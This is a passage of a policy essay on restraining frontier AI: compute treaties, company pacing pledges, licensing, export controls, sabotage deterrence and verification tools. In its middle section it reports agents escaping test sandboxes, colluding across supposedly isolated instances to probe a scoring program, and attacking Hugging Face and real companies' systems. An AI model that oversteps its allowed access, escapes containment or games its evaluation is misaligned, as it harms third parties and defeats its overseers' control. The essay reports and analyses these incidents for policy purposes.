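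Mueller reasons that if AI depends on all four, governing it would mean controlling the production and distribution of chips, the cloud companies, the data, the networks and the writing of software. He calls AI applications "so indistinguishable from computing as to render the concept of 'AI governance' meaningless". He concludes that attempts to govern AI separately would either fail or require "extraordinary centralizations of power". In an article in *Telecommunications Policy*, which the Internet Governance Project quoted in June 2026, he wrote that a moratorium would not work, but that if it did, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications technology).

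The chip adviser who writes as thedavidsj makes a narrower argument against the comparison with uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that a power company isn't making bombs without watching the people who use its electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors would have to look at what the users are doing. thedavidsj spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

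Supporters can answer Mueller without defining AI, because a treaty only has to define a class of chips. Alexander points out that an H100 costs far more than a laptop or phone, so a rule can easily leave consumer devices out. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. The boundary between AI chips and consumer devices might not last, though. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so they couldn't train AI.

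Mueller's argument is therefore weak against a rule that counts large clusters of specialised chips. It is stronger against the other measures treaty supporters want, because these come closer to the general control of computing that Mueller describes. MIRI would restrict research on training methods, which extends control to software and ideas, and its limit of 16 H100s would affect many universities and start-ups. Plan A's taps would affect anyone who uses AI for ordinary work.

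### Who gains from a limit

A treaty that fixed every country's chips at their present number would preserve the leader's advantage, while one that capped capability would let others catch up as the leader waited. Critics make both complaints, and which one applies depends on the treaty's design.

Schoemaker worries that countries with limited capacity are under pressure to align with powerful blocs instead of shaping their own future. MIRI's agreement gives grounds for that concern, since the United States and China would hold all the initial council seats and members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. A halt could also protect a leading company. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Fudan University, 2026) notes that Anthropic's call came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing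 doesn't establish a motive. Plan A, however, expects the leading companies to oppose its version, because without it power would concentrate in their hands.

The opposite worry is that a treaty would help America's rivals. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that other countries could ignore a pause and take the lead unless verification was ironclad. Effective verification would remove that objection, but a country can also catch up while obeying the rules. A reader commenting on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, praised its "China-empowering critique" of Plan A and asked how to design a deal that preserves the current balance of power. 1a3orn suggests that if the American economy came to depend more on AI chips than the Chinese economy did, China might gain by disabling both countries' chips.

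Plan A aims to close the gap. Under its ceiling, several countries would have roughly equal AI and none could gain a runaway advantage, which won't reassure anyone who thinks the United States should stay ahead. Krier also objects that forcing companies to publish their methods would remove their reason to invent new ones. Plan A says this is intentional, because nobody can take back an algorithm once it is known, and a secret project could use it.

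### A good treaty that governments might not keep

Other critics don't need to show that a treaty would do harm. Mueller's journal article argues that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, the governments that complied would have no way to enforce the deal on a sufficiently powerful state. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, grants that monitoring can help to reveal a violation. But it "cannot determine why either state should continue accepting the agreement" as technology, leaders and relative power change. (The engineering is a separate problem, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature.)

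*Why I think pause is impossible* bases a similar objection on game theory. Rivals can cooperate when they expect to keep dealing with each other, because cheating today costs them cooperation later. In the standard model, a state keeps a deal if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

A state gains R each year it complies with the treaty, T in the year it cheats, and P each year after the treaty collapses. It values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's. If P is lower than R, a patient enough state, with δ close enough to 1, complies. But the first country to build superintelligence might win permanently, and nobody could punish it afterwards. P would then be higher than R, and since T is higher too, no amount of patience would make compliance worthwhile.

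Treaty supporters dispute the value of P because they expect superintelligence to kill its builders too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a country that understood this would want to join, and Miotti (2026) takes the same view in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. If they are right, P is disastrously low, and even an impatient state should comply. The formula doesn't settle whether a treaty would hold, because that depends on what leaders believe about alignment and on whether others could stop a cheater before it finished.

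1a3orn points out that Plan A explains how each power could disable the other's chips, but not how they would settle a dispute before doing so. Radar can detect a missile launch, but warnings of an AI takeover might come from experts who disagree with one another. Governments might hesitate to sign a deal that exposes their economies to such disputed judgments. One of the plan's authors welcomed suggestions for better procedures and maintained that even with loose ones, the plan would be better than no deal. MIRI's text does contain procedures, but it requires consensus, so either power can block a decision.

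The Washington Free Beacon, in *The Perils of Pausing AI*, argues that an AI treaty will fail because the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Only a few states have acquired such weapons since that treaty took effect in 1970, so its record is mixed. But for those who think a single unsafe superintelligence would be fatal, an AI treaty that even a few states violated would not be enough.

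### Effort spent on a treaty

If a treaty cannot be achieved, campaigning for one might draw people and money away from work that could succeed. Krier complains that the theory behind fears of an AI takeover has hardly advanced lately because many safety researchers turned to governance and advocacy instead of basic research. Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, argues that fear of human-level AI distracts from digital governance. The Australian Institute of International Affairs would focus on controlling AI's most dangerous uses rather than stopping AI. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommended norms of responsible behaviour, such as limits on AI in influence operations, instead of locking down development.

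Such norms might be easier to agree on, but they wouldn't serve the same purpose. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* compares many narrow AI proposals to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear tests on one continent but didn't address the arms race. The essay distinguishes these proposals from agreements to prevent a global catastrophe, without dismissing them.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, concedes that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but thinks it is still worth pursuing, because a partial or badly executed version would also help. Tyler John, who is working on verification tools, wants to pursue more flexible plans alongside Plan A. Krier himself observes that activists, academics and laboratories are already working on many of the plan's components, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities.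 That weakens the charge of wasted effort, at least for Plan A. The charge applies better to campaigners who reject partial measures, as in the advice published with the *If Anyone Builds It* draft.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could investigate whether pursuing a treaty diverts effort by tracking where safety funding and staff go, and whether treaty campaigns reduce support for domestic rules. They could test part of Krier's claim about learning by comparing what safety researchers discover on older models with what they discover only on the newest. Part of Mueller's objection is also factual, and regulators can check it by counting the universities, companies and private users that a given chip limit would affect. Analysts can estimate from a treaty's text which countries would improve their relative position, though the answer would depend on how fast methods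 improve.

How likely superintelligence is to escape control and how likely governments are to turn chip controls into permanent repression are both factual questions, but nobody can check either directly without building the system or adopting the controls. Courts, legislatures and past surveillance programmes offer some evidence about the risk of repression, but none of them has dealt with a comparable power.

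Better evidence wouldn't settle how much privacy people should give up for a lower risk of extinction, or whether permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, as thedavidsj suggests it could be. It also wouldn't settle whether American leadership in AI is worth preserving for its own sake. The objection that a treaty would sacrifice AI's benefits also rests partly on values, because someone has to decide how long patients should wait for better medicine so that a danger of unknown size can be reduced, and whether those who want to build or those who want to stop bear the burden of proof.

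## Restraining frontier AI without a compute treaty

Without a compute treaty, companies can still choose to slow down, and a government can regulate developers on its own territory, deny chips to a rival country, or threaten to sabotage that country's AI projects. How far each measure would go depends on whether it restrains both the leading developer and that developer's rivals. Someone else may take the lead if only the leader slows down, and the most advanced work continues as before if only the rivals do.

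### Pledges and pauses by companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. They could keep training, but would take long enough over each advance to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Current models show plenty of worrying behaviour to study, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

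Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a hacking test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's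 model Claude also broke out of a supposedly sealed environment in one test and reached the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*.

Both companies then held back some of their work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reports differ on what prompted the suspension. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links it to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*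 (2026) links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and said that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though this is probably a slight underestimate. He expects more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before it lets a new model help with AI research. He estimates that continuing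 this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Unlike the one-time postponement, the wait interrupts self-improvement at every new model.

Amodei's wider plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trains models as well as test the finished ones. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

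Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist, objects in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps the power to redact. He also reports the investor David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. These are good reasons for a government to appoint and pay the evaluators. Still, the arrangement has already given outsiders information they would otherwise lack. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

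Coordination between companies might look easier than diplomacy, but it faces obstacles of its own. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, who all call AI a huge risk, can't settle the matter among themselves. One obstacle is competition law, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be forming an illegal cartel, and Amodei wants an exemption. Another is that companies can agree in principle without committing to much. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, but as Sinha points out, none of them named a rate of progress. A month earlier, Sinha writes, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had telephoned President Trump and stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator.

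On 30 November OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the company names no verifier or penalty, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI saying that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost"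 and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government can't take a company to court for ignoring it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor or a board committee also doesn't by itself limit how fast a company improves its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, whose company had signed, wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

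Self-restraint therefore limits the leading company only for as long as its managers choose, and it doesn't limit rivals. Anthropic has likewise said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is", in a statement Downes quotes in his commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

### Audits and licences in one country

A law can compel companies that would rather not slow down, but the US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026, 17 months after revoking the Biden administration's order, Trump signed one that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order (Fortune, 2026). The public might accept stricter measures. In an AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely,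 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

Amodei's November essay outlines a law Congress might pass. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and an outside evaluator, either a government agency or a licensed tester, would have to examine the model too. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the danger to the public was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. States could add stricter rules of their own, and a company that obeyed the law would remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

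This would amount to a licensing system, and its value would depend on whether regulators could judge what companies showed them. Mowshowitz doubts that the law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself submits one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another that it takes more seriously. Lifland supports the power to block models, but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit how much compute companies may use for AI research, a rule that takes less judgment to apply. He also likes the waiting period, although he estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. His estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

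Sacks argues that the leading companies need no permission to slow down, and that liability already makes a developer pay for its models' misbehaviour. Two chief executives added that customers abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha answers that OpenAI's agents attacked a third party, so customers had no particular reason to leave. A court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a much weaker protection against the disaster that treaty supporters fear.

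National law passes the first test as long as the leading developers work in the country that adopts it, and most of them are in the United States. It also binds their American competitors, which no company can do on its own. Its reach abroad is limited. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but a Chinese laboratory that trained a model for use in China could ignore it.

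How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about other countries' part in this. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

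The United States might lose less by slowing down than this suggests. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since it considers America the only country able to produce a frontier model. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. Chinese companies can learn from American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, so an American slowdown would give them less to copy. But a company that catches up by copying may still learn to advance the frontier itself, so the argument supports a delay of months much better than one of decades.

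Legislation is also slow, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Even so, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds domestic regulation more promising than international restraint, though its author is fairly pessimistic about both.

### Slowing the rival through export controls

The usual answer to foreign rivals is to deny them chips. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei wants stricter controls, better protection against the theft of models and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. He considers this part of pacing, because a larger lead would let democracies develop AI more slowly. He wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

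Chips alone have not given the United States a long lead over China. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at about 15%. Despite that fivefold advantage, Amodei puts the US lead at a year at most. The controls might still widen it, since each new generation of models needs more compute, but only if the government can keep chips from being smuggled or rented abroad.

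Export controls fail the first test because they don't limit how many chips an American company can buy or what it does with them. They may even speed it up, because chips that can't go to China are available to customers at home. The time they gain helps safety only if something else makes the leader slow down. Amodei wants a domestic speed limit for that reason, but a government could easily adopt the controls and skip the limit. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

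Controls can also make the rival less willing to cooperate. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, as NDTV reported in *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Sinha cites a mathematical model of a two-country race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The country behind stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. The model concerns that country's motives, however, and chip controls could still work by limiting its capabilities, if they kept it far enough behind.

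### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might also restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

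"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states are already deterred from racing to build superintelligence, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If one state came close, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project, whether they feared that state's dominance or that it would lose control of the AI. They could begin with espionage and covert interference in training, then move to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this has little to gain by trying.

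The threat is credible if the rival would be better off carrying it out:

s × L > C

Here s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, L is the loss the rival expects if the project continues, and C is the loss it expects from attacking, including from retaliation. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible will estimate L as too low to justify an attack. Spreading a project over many hidden sites would reduce s. The threat will deter the leader only if the leader believes that its rival has made this calculation and would act on it.

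Unclear red lines make that harder. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no single event marks the start of AI self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum from AI writing code to filter data, which companies have allowed for years, to AI building its successor without human involvement. A rival would have to pick a point on that spectrum and then recognise from outside when a project had reached it. Acting too soon would mean attacking ordinary commercial work, but by the time the rival was certain, the project might already have succeeded.

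The other main objection is the risk of escalation. A government whose data centres have been hit may not know whether more attacks are coming, and it may retaliate against other kinds of targets. This could lead to war between two nuclear powers, even if the training run that prompted the attack would never have produced superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond that governments should explain to each other beforehand how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. They would put data centres far from cities to reduce the deaths from a strike. They also suggest inspections, partly done by AI, to show that a project is harmless without exposing its secrets. These steps would make the threat safer, but the explanations and inspections need cooperation between governments that distrust each other, and governments that achieved it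 would already have much of what a treaty requires.

In theory, the threat restrains both the leader and its rivals, which none of the other measures does. But it sets no limit below the red line, so companies could race up to that line. The threat seems more useful as a reason to accept inspections than as a replacement for them.

### Which measures could lead to a treaty

Amodei's plan for dealing with China has four levels of agreement. The first is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a speed limit on self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause, which he considers unlikely. He models the speed limit on SALT, the American and Soviet talks that led to missile limits in the 1970s.

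Sinha thinks the comparison fails because satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. He points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other states could not reliably detect them. The first AI agreements should, on that precedent, cover whatever the parties can already check. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons would be easier to accept than a speed limit but not obviously easier to verify, because a small group could break it with a downloaded model. Counting chips is easier than checking compliance with either, so a government that wanted a verifiable speed limit would probably have to express it partly in compute. Lifland's cap on research compute does this for one country.

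National law would do the most to prepare for such a limit. A treaty can't work unless each government knows where its own large clusters are and can order their operators to stop, and a licensing system would provide both the knowledge and the authority. American and Chinese rules could begin separately and become the terms of a joint agreement once each side could check the other's figures. Outside evaluators would also help, because companies and inspectors would learn how to examine a training run without revealing trade secrets. The evaluators would first need to work for a public body, since Beijing is unlikely to trust inspectors chosen by Anthropic or OpenAI.

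Export controls could provide records of who buys advanced chips, and Washington could offer to relax them as part of a deal. But Beijing would have little reason to sign one if the controls were still meant to keep China permanently behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will reject any deal that fixes it in second place.

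## The case for preparing an agreement while doubting it

Several researchers and many employees of AI companies doubt that governments will ever sign a compute treaty, or that they should, but still want inspectors to have working tools. They reason that a government can't choose an agreement it has no way to check, however much it comes to want one, and that the tools for checking take time to build.

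### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers think their companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace frontier development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or mention compute.

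Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed, according to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the request came partly from companies that any pacing rules would bind.

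Some signers said they were unsure whether anyone would ever need the tools. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, can imagine an urgent need for a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, and asks why people wouldn't at least try to have that option.

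### What Fist and Khan recommend

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accept only part of the letter's reasoning in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. They find good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, but less evidence that this is speeding up progress. Anthropic's measurements show a faster trend for its recent models, while the research group Epoch AI had seen no acceleration as of August. Fist and Khan consider the dangers plausible but hard to measure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and five colleagues write that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", partly because governments might regulate badly.

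Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend preparing anyway. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, they set five conditions for any measure the government takes now. It should target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never arrive. It shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries, and it shouldn't create a regulator whose powers someone is likely to misuse.

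They judge that 23 measures pass, six of them on verification and two on diplomacy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to fund prototypes, lend out test equipment and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for riskier research, as it did under an earlier name to find ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. American officials would use the new dialogue with China to draft shared guidelines on automated research and to discuss which verification tools each side might use. An optimistic estimate in the Institute for Progress report is that barely 50 people worldwide now work on technical AI verification.

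If pacing became necessary, the government would set danger thresholds for automated research. When a company crossed one, officials would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. AI could still improve faster than it does today. This is much milder than MIRI's halt, but it would be harder to verify. The same chips could keep running on other work, so inspectors could not rely on counting them.

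### Why start before governments want a deal

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verification affects what governments are willing to consider, and that investment now "can shape the political possibilities of tomorrow". Critics of a treaty often treat political will as the main obstacle, but two rivals may both prefer a deal to a race and still refuse it because neither can check whether the other complies. If they gain a way to check, they can reach a deal without any change in what they want.

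Their historical example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible. The treaty also required a Soviet leadership willing to admit American inspectors, which better methods alone couldn't have produced. The 1963 test ban is perhaps better evidence, since its exemption for underground tests shows that the available verification methods influenced what the governments agreed to.

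Harack and colleagues also compare what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. In their forecast, rules on computation in data centres, which a compute treaty needs, go from unverifiable to verifiable. Arrangements for detecting and responding to AI emergencies go from "no" to "maybe", while rules on AI weapons remain hard to verify. The forecast assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can split training among small sites, algorithms may improve quickly, and an agreement may have to cover secret military work. But it is still a forecast, and some of its authors, including Scher of MIRI, design verification schemes themselves.

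Political will can change much faster than that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter, which asked only for the option of slowing down. By early September he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, as Sloan (2026) records in *Pacing consensus*. On 3 December, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Engineers can't develop tamper-resistant monitoring equipment in four weeks, and after a serious accident leaders might want an agreement even sooner.

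The Institute for Progress team warns that governments that wanted a deal today would probably have to rely on mass inspections or shut data centres down, so pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it". The team also fears that a frightened public would demand blunt measures, and notes that fourteen American states were already considering moratoriums on data centres. Someone who opposes a halt might therefore still fund verification, because tools that can distinguish dangerous work from harmless work would give politicians a milder option.

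The schedule is a problem for this argument. Altman wants OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a five-year effort starting now would end in late 2031. If the companies are right about their progress, the best tools will arrive too late. The Institute for Progress team partly accepts this and wants intelligence agencies to prepare to monitor foreign data centres on their own in the meantime. Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that confidential computing, a feature of current AI chips that keeps data secret during processing, is probably good enough for checking ordinary commercial models.

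### How much the option has to be worth

Let p be the chance that governments come to want an agreement, V the benefit of having the tools ready at that moment, and C the cost of preparing them. Preparation pays when

p × V > C

If p is 5%, which is only an illustration since nobody has a reliable estimate, V has to be more than twenty times C. A programme that cost $500 million would have to be worth more than $10 billion if governments used it. Anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously will think that requirement is easy to meet.

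The required multiple is harder to reach than it looks, though. V is the value of having good tools instead of improvising with crude ones, not the value of preventing a catastrophe, so it would be small if improvised inspections worked nearly as well. The tools might also fail, and if they have only an even chance of working when governments need them, the required multiple doubles to 40.

Governments might also use them badly. Suppose one in five of the agreements they came to want would do as much harm as a good one does good. The average benefit would fall to 60% of V, and the multiple would rise to about 67. If half were harmful, the average benefit would be zero, and no multiple would be high enough.

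The argument therefore works better for people who think a treaty would be good but is unlikely than for people who think it would be bad. Krier, who expects states to abuse this kind of control, could consistently reject the preparation even if it were free. For him, the claim by Harack and colleagues is a further reason to refuse, because tools that make an agreement possible also make it more likely. Fist and Khan are in between, because they worry about bad regulation but expect it to be worse without preparation.

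### False confidence

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have shown that organisations can run code they have all inspected on each other's private data without revealing the data, but only in a demonstration among partners. Harack himself says it might be foolhardy to bet that current confidential computing would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also warns that those trying to evade verification may be extremely capable, and that locating a data centre reveals little about what it does. Leaders who mistook a demonstration for a finished tool might sign a deal that only the honest side kept, which could be worse than no deal.

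The Institute for Progress proposal includes a contest to expose such weaknesses. Each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips, run real training or inference on it, and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This should reveal flaws that a friendly demonstration would miss. However, the clusters would draw less than about a megawatt, and no team would have a great power's budget or intelligence services, so the contest could rule out bad methods more reliably than it could confirm that a method works.

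### Tools with other uses

Some of the proposed tools would reveal very little. A power meter could indicate what type of work the chips are doing. An AI inspector could examine confidential files, report only whether a party had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. But the same plan includes a registry of AI chips and more spying on Chinese AI companies, either of which officials could use for purposes unrelated to a treaty.

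Two of the five conditions conflict here. A measure should be useful even if the risks never arrive, and nobody should be likely to misuse it. Harack lists many everyday uses for verification, such as proving to customers which model is answering them or that a company isn't copying their data. These uses help pay for the tools, but they also mean the tools may be running in data centres long before a treaty limits what governments can do with them. A device that was useful only for a treaty could stay in the laboratory until then.

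In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes that pacing would give some group of people a collective way to steer AI, and that there are reasons to worry about this. His answer is to work out the best way to do it. That is reasonable, but then the preparation has to include legal safeguards. The six verification measures are almost entirely technical, and none would limit what officials may do with the information they collect.

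### Preparation in place of action

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the July letter plays down the danger. He says that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. The letter commits its signers to nothing, so on this view a company can sound responsible by asking for the tools to slow down later while it trains new models as fast as before.

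The companies' later conduct gives some support to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work in the following months, and Anthropic has since called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing "as soon as possible". But the Center for American Progress notes that after pausing training on new models, both largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. The Hugging Face attack may well explain the pauses better than the letter. Mowshowitz, who would go further than the letter, thinks it won so many signatures because it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one. Probably few of the signatories would have signed Soares's version.

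A more serious weakness is that nobody has said when to use the option. The Institute for Progress team wants thresholds but leaves CAISI to set them, and explicitly doesn't recommend that governments or companies commit to acting on them. Without a commitment, officials could respond to each new warning by calling for more preparation. Congress could reduce that risk by giving CAISI a deadline to publish the thresholds and requiring the government to respond publicly whenever a company crosses one.

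### Which preparations come first

"Explore every option" is poor guidance for an official with a limited budget or a field of 50 people. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the 23 measures would give countries more moves to make, but the five conditions only determine which moves are acceptable and don't rank them. The measures range from verification prizes to power lines and data-centre permits.

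Some of the measures may also work against each other. One reader of Fist and Khan objected that extending America's lead seems to require the research that pacing is supposed to restrain. Like Amodei, the Institute for Progress team expects a longer lead to give more time, and it also wants the bargaining power. It estimates the lead at about eight months and thinks tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. But the United States would then be asking China to help develop verification while trying harder to keep China behind. Rivalry doesn't rule out such cooperation. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union collaborated on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War.

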